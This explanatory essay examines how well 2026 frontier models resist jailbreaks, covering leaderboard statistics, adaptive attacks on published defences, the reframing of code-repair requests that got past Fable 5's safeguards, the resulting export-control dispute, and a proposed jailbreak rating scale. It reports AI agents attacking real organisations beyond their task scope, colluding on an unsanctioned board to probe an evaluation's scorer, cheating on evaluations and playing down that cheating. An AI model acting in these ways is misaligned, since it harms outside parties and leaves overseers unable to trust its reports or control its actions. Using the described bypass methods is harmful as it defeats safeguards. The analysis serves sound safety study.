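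The four models behaved much more alike when nobody was attacking them. The researchers put each of the 360 requests to each model ten times in plain words. Fable 5 never complied, Sol and Gemini each complied at least once with one request, and Grok complied at least once with 15. When asked whether the requests were harmful, the models labelled them harmful or blocked them as harmful in every case but one, a request that Grok called safe. A test that used only plain requests would therefore have missed nearly all of the difference between Grok and Fable 5 under attack.

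### What zero in a thousand rules out

Suppose that a share *p* of all the attacks FAR.AI's program could assemble are universal jailbreaks for some model. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is

(1 − *p*)^1000

If *p*, the chance that a single draw produces a successful attack, is 0.3%, the chance of finding no successes in 1,000 draws is about 5%. A tester who finds none in 1,000 draws can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws.

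The 67 techniques combine in more than 100 million valid ways, so a rate of 0.3% would amount to more than 300,000 combinations, and an attacker needs only one. The result therefore does not rule out a very large number of universal jailbreaks on Fable 5 and Sol, though it gives no reason to think that there are any.

The $14,200 figure is the same limit expressed in dollars. It depends mainly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, so it is identical for Fable 5, Sol, and biology on Grok and Gemini, where random search also found nothing. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and all had failed, the figure would have roughly doubled.

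The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. The expert's 500 failures against Fable 5 and Sol are informative because the expert evidently knew what tends to work, but they can't lower the 0.3% limit because they aren't a random sample. Timm and colleagues also left out what they call dynamic attacks, which adjust to the target's responses. These attacks cost more to run, but the researchers expect them to do better against the strongest systems.

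The judging was also strict. People checked the automated judges against 600 hand-labelled answers and found that they missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If these mistakes fell evenly across requests, an attack would have to work on about 98% of them to score 75%. Grok and Gemini are therefore probably weaker than their counts suggest, and an attack that worked on nine requests in ten could have gone uncounted on any of the models. There is no sign this happened on the strong models. In 200 audited attempts on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, people found no real successes. That is reassuring, but it also means nobody has measured how often the judges miss successes on models like these.

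### The same model before its release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, got a very different result on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved its safeguards over several rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, apparently without reducing its skill. This is OpenAI's account of AISI's work, but it is unflattering to OpenAI, which is a reason to believe it.

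Timing may explain part of the difference. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, and by the launch it had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after these repairs.

AISI also had much better access. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, see the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, and follow the written reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer. An attacker with this information can tell how close each attempt came to succeeding and what led to its detection. FAR.AI saw only what a paying customer sees, and its attacks would not have adapted to the extra information anyway.

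The two groups also wanted different things from the model. FAR.AI scored answers in a chat, while AISI's jailbreaks could keep an agent working on a long attack. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would soon find it too much work.

The repairs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. AISI had succeeded again after each earlier round of improvements, and it expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Access and adaptation probably mattered more, but nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects. That would require giving adaptive attackers an ordinary customer's account on the released system and recording how long they took.

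Something similar happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that AISI found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours and could not verify OpenAI's fix. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 and found none. Fable 5 also had a perfect score on the leaderboard a month after the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak. A perfect score evidently does not mean that nobody has broken the model or that nobody will.

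OpenAI had searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. It tested the best one on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced Sol's performance. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

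The 0% shows only that the repair stopped the attack that prompted it. As Nate Thomas would point out, it doesn't show how hard it is to find a new one. OpenAI also reports that, on a deliberately difficult test set, its monitoring caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases but only 80.6% of those in cyber, the domain where AISI's attacks succeeded.

### When the attacker adapts

Defences have looked good against fixed attacks before. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

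They did this by adapting familiar methods to each defence. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the results and revises the most promising inputs. In some attacks, a language model proposed the inputs and learned from its scores, and in others a search program proposed them. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

Two defences that emphasise the user's instructions over planted text let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive search raised this to more than 95% for both. The success rate of attacks on a model trained to resist planted instructions rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors placed around a model missed more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the best missed 71%.

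A defence called MELON shows why a fixed test can mislead. It runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to planted text. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about this design. An attacker who knew about the second run could write text that had a different effect in it, and succeeded 95% of the time. A fixed test built from old attacks would not have included that trick, because nobody had needed it before.

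The study tested ten of the 12 defences against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, so its evidence about jailbreaks is limited. But the two jailbreak defences did no better. Circuit breaking, the method that scrambles a model's processing of forbidden subjects, failed on every request in a standard set, and an optimised protective prompt failed on 96% to 98%.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers as much computing power as they wanted and often let them see a detector's confidence score. They deliberately tested only whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Most of the detectors were fairly small models, much simpler than the layered systems around Fable 5 and Sol. The researchers acknowledge that such detectors still stop unsophisticated attackers. They conclude that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and only if the testers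 tried as hard as they could to break it.

On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer that reports only automated attacks may therefore be leaving out the most effective ones.

### Seventeen hundred hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers were not among the 12, and they have a better record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design. Anthropic writes a "constitution" listing the kinds of content it forbids and permits, and uses it to generate many training examples. It trains two classifiers on these examples, one to check requests and one to check answers. The request classifier also looks for attempts to get around the answer classifier, so an attacker has to fool both.

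*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the second version, in which a classifier reads the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it. An answer that looks harmless alone can be plainly harmful once the question is known. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The system also uses simple probes that read the model's internal activations.

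Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on this version, and none got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The system refused only 0.05% of real users' traffic, so it did not get this result by refusing everything.

The bar for a successful attack was high, however. An attack that got full answers to six of the eight questions (75%) would have counted as a failure, although 75% was the threshold FAR.AI used for a universal jailbreak. Perez and Sharma's result also depends on the methods those attackers knew.

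In February 2026, a month after those results were published, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it nearly always got past Anthropic's classifiers. Those classifiers may not have been exactly the version that had withstood 1,700 hours of attacks. Even so, a long run of failures by skilled people lost much of its value as evidence once someone invented a new method.

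### Is it true that nobody can prevent jailbreaks?

The gap between the developers makes the broadest version of this claim hard to defend. The same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the other two, and the estimated cost of finding one differed more than a hundredfold. When an attack built from public techniques works on Grok, it shows that Grok's developer did not prevent something that Anthropic and OpenAI could prevent, but it is not evidence of a limit that the whole field shares.

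FAR.AI argues that known defences would stop every weakness it found, and attributes the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with a model in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system that July. FAR.AI's own figures offer some support for crediting these safeguards. Biology was the only domain in which filters blocked most of the plain requests on all four models before the model generated anything, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak on Grok or Gemini. Sol's chemistry results do not fit this pattern, because these filters stopped hardly any plain chemical requests and the attacks failed anyway.

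MIRI's claim that a few words are enough to jailbreak any AI no longer fits the best-defended systems, at least in the domains their developers care about most. Its observation that people often find a jailbreak within hours has held up better. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, AISI's Xander Davies said that his specialist team had broken every system it had tested, but that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some.

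So far, some developers can stop people who assemble attacks from publicly available parts, but none has shown that it can stop a skilled team that adapts and has inside information. Most of the attackers a company should worry about fall between these two, such as a capable criminal group with ordinary accounts and a few months to work. Neither FAR.AI nor AISI directly tested that kind of attacker.

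Safeguards that stop attacks can also obstruct legitimate users, which the leaderboard does not measure. FAR.AI scored only harmful requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would tie for first. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and admits that they get in the way of some legitimate users.

A company's success in blocking attacks may not protect the public much either. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can try Grok. Unless only the strongest models can provide the information, whether the user gets it depends largely on the comparable model with the weakest safeguards.

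### Resistance and alignment

When every attack on a model fails, much of the resistance may come from outside the model, so the failures don't prove that the model has good values. When FAR.AI put its harmful requests to Fable 5 in plain words, Anthropic's systems blocked every one before the model generated anything. Those trials therefore show nothing about how Fable 5 itself would have answered.

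Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model produces a harmful answer to an input *x*, and let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the safeguards around it let such an answer through. The probability that the user receives the answer is then

*b*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) × *s*(*x*)

A developer can make *b* tiny by reducing *s* alone. If the model complied with half of all disguised requests, but the classifiers let through only one harmful answer in a thousand, one request in 2,000 would succeed. An outside tester would see an extremely resistant system. But the classifiers don't change the model's weights, so without them the model would still comply half the time.

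OpenAI reports *m* separately for some tests. Without the full set of safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. On requests for severely dangerous biology, it gave a safe response 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (95.8%). So the stronger protection against cyber misuse at Sol's launch came largely from the safeguards OpenAI had put around the model. In OpenAI's own coding tests, the model became somewhat more likely over the same period to go beyond what its user intended, including by taking actions nobody had requested. OpenAI says this remains rare.

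A perfect filter on forbidden subjects may not detect that kind of behaviour. Suppose the supermarket's cooking assistant can now place orders, and its dessert filter never fails. A customer asks for a week of dinners for under £40, and the assistant stays within the limit by using a discount voucher that belongs to somebody else. The filter doesn't block the order, because the customer's request was innocent and there is no dessert in the basket.

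### Harm that nobody requested

In July 2026, AISI ran a routine test of how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. Some of the agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". SecurityBrief UK reported 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI later worked with the software-hosting site GitHub to remove what an agent had left there. Nobody had jailbroken either model, but AISI had switched off the filters against misuse and given the agents access to the internet.

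Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so the two models that took all 19 actions are also the two on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. A system can therefore rank highest for resistance to jailbreaks while the model inside it, without its filters, sometimes attacks targets that nobody gave it. These results do not show that resistant systems are more likely to overstep, because there are no comparable figures for Grok or Gemini.

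METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated another case that summer, a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's August 2026 account, OpenAI agents broke into the company during a cyber evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

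The agents in these incidents were not obeying an attacker, but their behavior is still not simple to interpret. OpenAI points out that the agents in AISI's test were instructed to act as cybersecurity experts in networks designed to mimic real ones. An agent told to break into an imitation company might mistake a real website for part of the exercise. That would be a dangerous error, but a different fault from knowingly ignoring the limits. The same confusion may explain what happened in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.

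A simulation avoids some of this confusion, because the testers control every target and can give different models the same task. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, attacked the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

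The evidence on Sol points more towards excessive persistence than hostility. OpenAI attributes most of the increase in Sol's unwanted behaviour to persistence in completing tasks. In AISI's cyber evaluations, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In another AISI test, Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarised its work. But AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted when it tested for this. By the definition used here, a model that breaks rules to finish its task is still misaligned, because its developer intended it to finish the task within the rules.

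One could call these tests unfair because the filters were off. AISI stressed that the configurations in its July test were not on sale. A cyber classifier might well have stopped many of the actions, since it can block attack code whether the idea came from the user or the model. That is a good reason to keep the classifiers running. But testers have to remove them to measure what a model can do, and Anthropic gives trusted partners a version with fewer of them. In those settings, people have to rely much more on what the model is disposed to do.

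In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A better filter for users' harmful requests would not have fixed this problem.

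## What happened when a government acted on a jailbreak?

Whereas OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic had to shut down two models in June 2026 because of a US government order, three days after releasing them. A jailbreak had prompted the order. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used its export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

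### Three days in June

In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of American companies so they could repair their software before attackers caught up. Mythos could find unknown flaws in programs that experts had studied for decades, and could combine several of them into an attack without human help. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the plan several times and nobody had objected.

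*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the next few days. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week, found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of Anthropic's competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

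At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. If some of them reported their own bypasses, the Amazon report was only part of the government's evidence.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. US rules treat giving a foreigner access as an export even within the United States, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it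 had cut off access for everyone.

### What the government said

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw the letter. An unnamed official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. Another source on the government's side complained that Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as an isolated case, and said there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix it or to pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved". Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

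Officials had other worries about Anthropic. The company had fought the Pentagon over whether the military could use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied having such links. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

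The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and had fewer safeguards to bypass. A jailbreak that bypasses Fable 5's safeguards is little reason to take Mythos 5 away from those partners. The wider worry about foreign access better explains why the order included Mythos 5.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. When she wrote Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

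By her account, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker can use the repairs as a list of weaknesses. The test scripts raise a similar problem, because one way to check a repair is to try to trigger the old flaw, which an attacker also has to do.

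Moussouris nevertheless denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. Finding, repairing and testing are everyday work for defenders, and she thought that trying to stop the model from helping with it would only make the model worse for them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could review code in much the same way.

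The signatures are weak evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read it. They are better evidence about the other models, because the signatories say people in their profession were already using some of them for this work.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic had strong reasons to play the finding down. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its best product was offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company said that other public models could find these flaws without any bypass, and that withdrawing every model with a similar finding would stop nearly all new releases.

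Anthropic's post of 30 June disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had by then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

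If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Moussouris and the open letter support the general point, and both Amazon and the government had the report and could run the comparison themselves. But Anthropic published few details of its tests. Such details matter because the task is easier for a model shown the right ten lines than for one that has to search a whole program, and easier with fifty tries than with one.

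Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But according to CNAS, Anthropic's own documentation for the model reported that in testing before release, Britain's AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if AISI's method unlocked only a limited range of tasks, though a limited jailbreak can still keep an agent working on something harmful.

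### The safety margin and the grades of jailbreak

Anthropic's verdict on the Amazon finding depends on where it chose to set its classifiers. Requests about computer security range from plainly innocent to plainly dangerous. If a classifier starts blocking exactly where the danger begins, even a small mistake can let a dangerous request through. Anthropic therefore also blocks some requests that fall before that point and are probably innocent, a range called the safety margin. A wider margin stops more dangerous requests that the classifier misjudges, but it also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model.

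In its July follow-up, Anthropic sorted security work into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or breaking into a client's network to test it, are normal work for professionals and useful to criminals. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
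- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large share of them as a precaution.
- Benign uses include debugging and repairing simple or known flaws. The classifiers should allow them, although they sometimes make mistakes.

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much dangerous help they obtain. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a blocked request that falls in the safety margin or, sometimes, in the ambiguous area just beyond it. The customer who talked the supermarket's assistant into giving him a banana bread recipe used a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

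The exploit demonstration makes Anthropic's claim that the technique involved only routine defensive work look generous. Anthropic's own later high-risk list includes writing exploits, and the company says it blocks their automatic generation. One can argue that a short demonstration against a known flaw is only a test, and Anthropic's definition of "minor" leaves room for ambiguous cases.

This is a general weakness of the grades. The developer decides how wide the margin is and what lies beyond it, so a company whose model is jailbroken has a lot of influence over whether the jailbreak is graded as minor.

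### The repair and the return

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in a very small share of cases, Fable 5 may still give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers using the trick, and that the classifier catches 99 of them but also flags one innocent request in a thousand. It would then block about 1,000 innocent requests, or about ten for every attack it caught. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, and Anthropic's own tests showed that it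 could find the same flaws.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The extra false alarms support her second prediction, but the 99% block rate counts against the first. That rate applies only to the technique Amazon had already found, though, and a new wording might get through more often.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The phrase is Anthropic's, and the company gave no test results to support it. If this account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5 while the old safeguards were in place.

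On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it went offline.

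Besides a classifier, Anthropic had by then promised the government that it would give official testers early access to future models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much these promises contributed to Lutnick's decision to lift the controls, so the decision does not prove that the repair had removed the danger.

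### Was the order a reasonable response?

The government's case depends less on what Amazon's researchers extracted from Fable 5 than on how soon they extracted anything, so their trick need not have been dangerous in itself. Fable 5 contains the same model as Mythos 5, and its safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards within about two days. Someone else might get further, and officials had no quick way to find out how far.

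Anthropic answers that the safety margin exists to absorb failures like this one. If small failures in the margin are common and seldom lead to large ones beyond it, the Amazon report was little reason for alarm. The later evidence is mixed. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 in July was a universal jailbreak, but they came after the repair. AISI's quick success before the release suggests that a specialist team could do much more than Amazon had.

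The choice of remedy is harder to defend. The order cut off allied governments and American defenders along with everyone else, and 90 minutes was too short for the obvious check of giving the same code to a few other models. CNAS lists several milder responses, such as patching the jailbreak or limiting access to users with verified identities. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

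The government also did not apply a consistent threshold. AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol were more serious by Anthropic's grades than the jailbreak the government acted on, but they led to no reported order of this kind. The government's action is therefore poor evidence of how severe that jailbreak was.

### The jailbreak and the five claims

The Amazon report supports the claim that the safeguards failed on this input. Fable 5 refused a request, then gave much the same help when the researchers described the task differently. Moussouris would object that a model should help people repair code, and Anthropic lists much of that work as benign. But Anthropic intended its classifiers to block some of the output, if only as a precaution, and called the technique a bypass when it trained a new classifier to stop it.

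The bypass also shows that Fable 5 can find certain flaws and demonstrate at least one of them. Whether that counts as a harmful capability depends on the comparison with weaker models, which supported Anthropic's position. The bypass revealed nothing about the abilities that had originally worried officials. They already knew about those from Anthropic, which had been describing them since April.

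The report adds little to Anthropic's own admission about reliable prevention. The company wrote at launch that Fable 5 would probably not be fully robust, and on 12 June it said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Its fix showed that it could close one gap in under three weeks with outside help. Like the LayerX example, the case also shows that a defender and an attacker can ask for the same repair in the same words, a limit that better classifiers may not remove.

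The public record of the case contains little evidence about how well Anthropic understood its system. Anthropic had predicted that narrow jailbreaks would appear, but anyone who had followed the subject since 2022 could have made the same prediction. It would have been much better evidence if Anthropic had predicted that requests to repair code would get through while other disguises failed. The quick fix is also weak evidence, because Anthropic could train the new classifier without knowing why the attack worked.

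The report provides almost no evidence of misalignment. The researchers asked a model to repair some code, and it did. In one case it also wrote a demonstration of an exploit, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports that the model did anything the researchers did not want.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Much of the June dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Software security has for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws so that companies know which to repair first. Anthropic modelled its proposal for jailbreaks on CVSS, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, and published a draft in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*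 calls Anthropic's draft strikingly similar to the Forum's framework, though the site could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped to write the framework.

A rater gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
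| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target and cannot be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

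Capability gain and scope measure severity, while how easy the jailbreak is to find and to use measures likelihood. The rater adds the results to get an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how high or low that rating can be, so a jailbreak that offers no gain cannot be rated high just because it is easy to find and use, and one that offers a large gain cannot get the lowest rating just because it is obscure.

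A zero means that ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies and the usual ratings for software flaws, should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless or that the developer may ignore it. What counts as a zero also changes as other tools improve. In its July draft, Anthropic gave the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

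### One invented case

Suppose that a researcher gets a commercial model to find serious, previously unknown flaws in web-server software. The model should refuse this task, and no other public model can do it. The model performs worse than it would without safeguards. The method works on many web servers but not for any other kind of attack. An expert has to steer the conversation for an hour each time, and the researcher spent a lot of money on failed attempts before finding the method. Six months later, someone publishes a program that automates the steering. A year after that, several models with weaker safeguards can find the same flaws for anyone who asks.

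The scores in the table are one plausible reading of the scale.

| | When the researcher finds it | After publication | After other models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 9 | 7, but the zero gain overrides it |

The jailbroken model behaves the same way throughout. The rise from 3 to 9 comes entirely from changes in what an attacker needs to know and do, and the final drop comes from other companies' products. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for a team deciding what to repair first, but a critic who cited the 9 as proof that the developer had lost control of the model would be misreading the scale.

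Most of the argument over Fable 5 falls under the first row. The Amazon technique deserved a zero if Anthropic's tests were right and it offered no gain, but a 3 if it gave access to the abilities of Mythos, as some officials seem to have feared. Running the Amazon code through other models would have done much to settle which score was right.

### Problems with the scale

The result depends on who makes the comparison. A developer whose model has just been jailbroken will usually have the best information about the jailbreak and the strongest interest in a low score. In its own June proposal, CNAS recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on models from across the industry. It also proposed judging separately whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended agent task. That distinction mattered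 for Fable 5, because AISI needed hours to jailbreak it for one exchange and days for an extended agent task.

The moving baseline creates a different problem. If one careless company releases a model that will help with some attack, the ratings of jailbreaks that get the same help from other models fall to zero. This is correct as a measure of how much those jailbreaks expand a single attacker's options. But because the scale measures only what a jailbreak adds to the existing danger, the ratings could improve each year while the public's exposure got worse.

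Version 1.0 is a draft. According to Kumari, the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime, so a government could not yet use them to set a firm threshold for intervening.

Even a finished version would reveal little about understanding or alignment, because it rates what an attacker gains. Suppose that two jailbreaks of different developers' models each score 9. One developer predicted the attack in detail but left it unblocked because blocking it would have caused too many false alarms. The other has no idea why the attack works, which is a problem that the scores do not measure. Similarly, a strange string of characters that makes a model break its rules but yields only textbook information would score zero for capability gain. Researchers might still learn more from it about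 how refusal works than from a jailbreak that scores 12.

The scale also does not cover harm that begins without a jailbreak. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did many things nobody had asked for, but no user had tricked them into doing so, so there was no jailbreak to rate.
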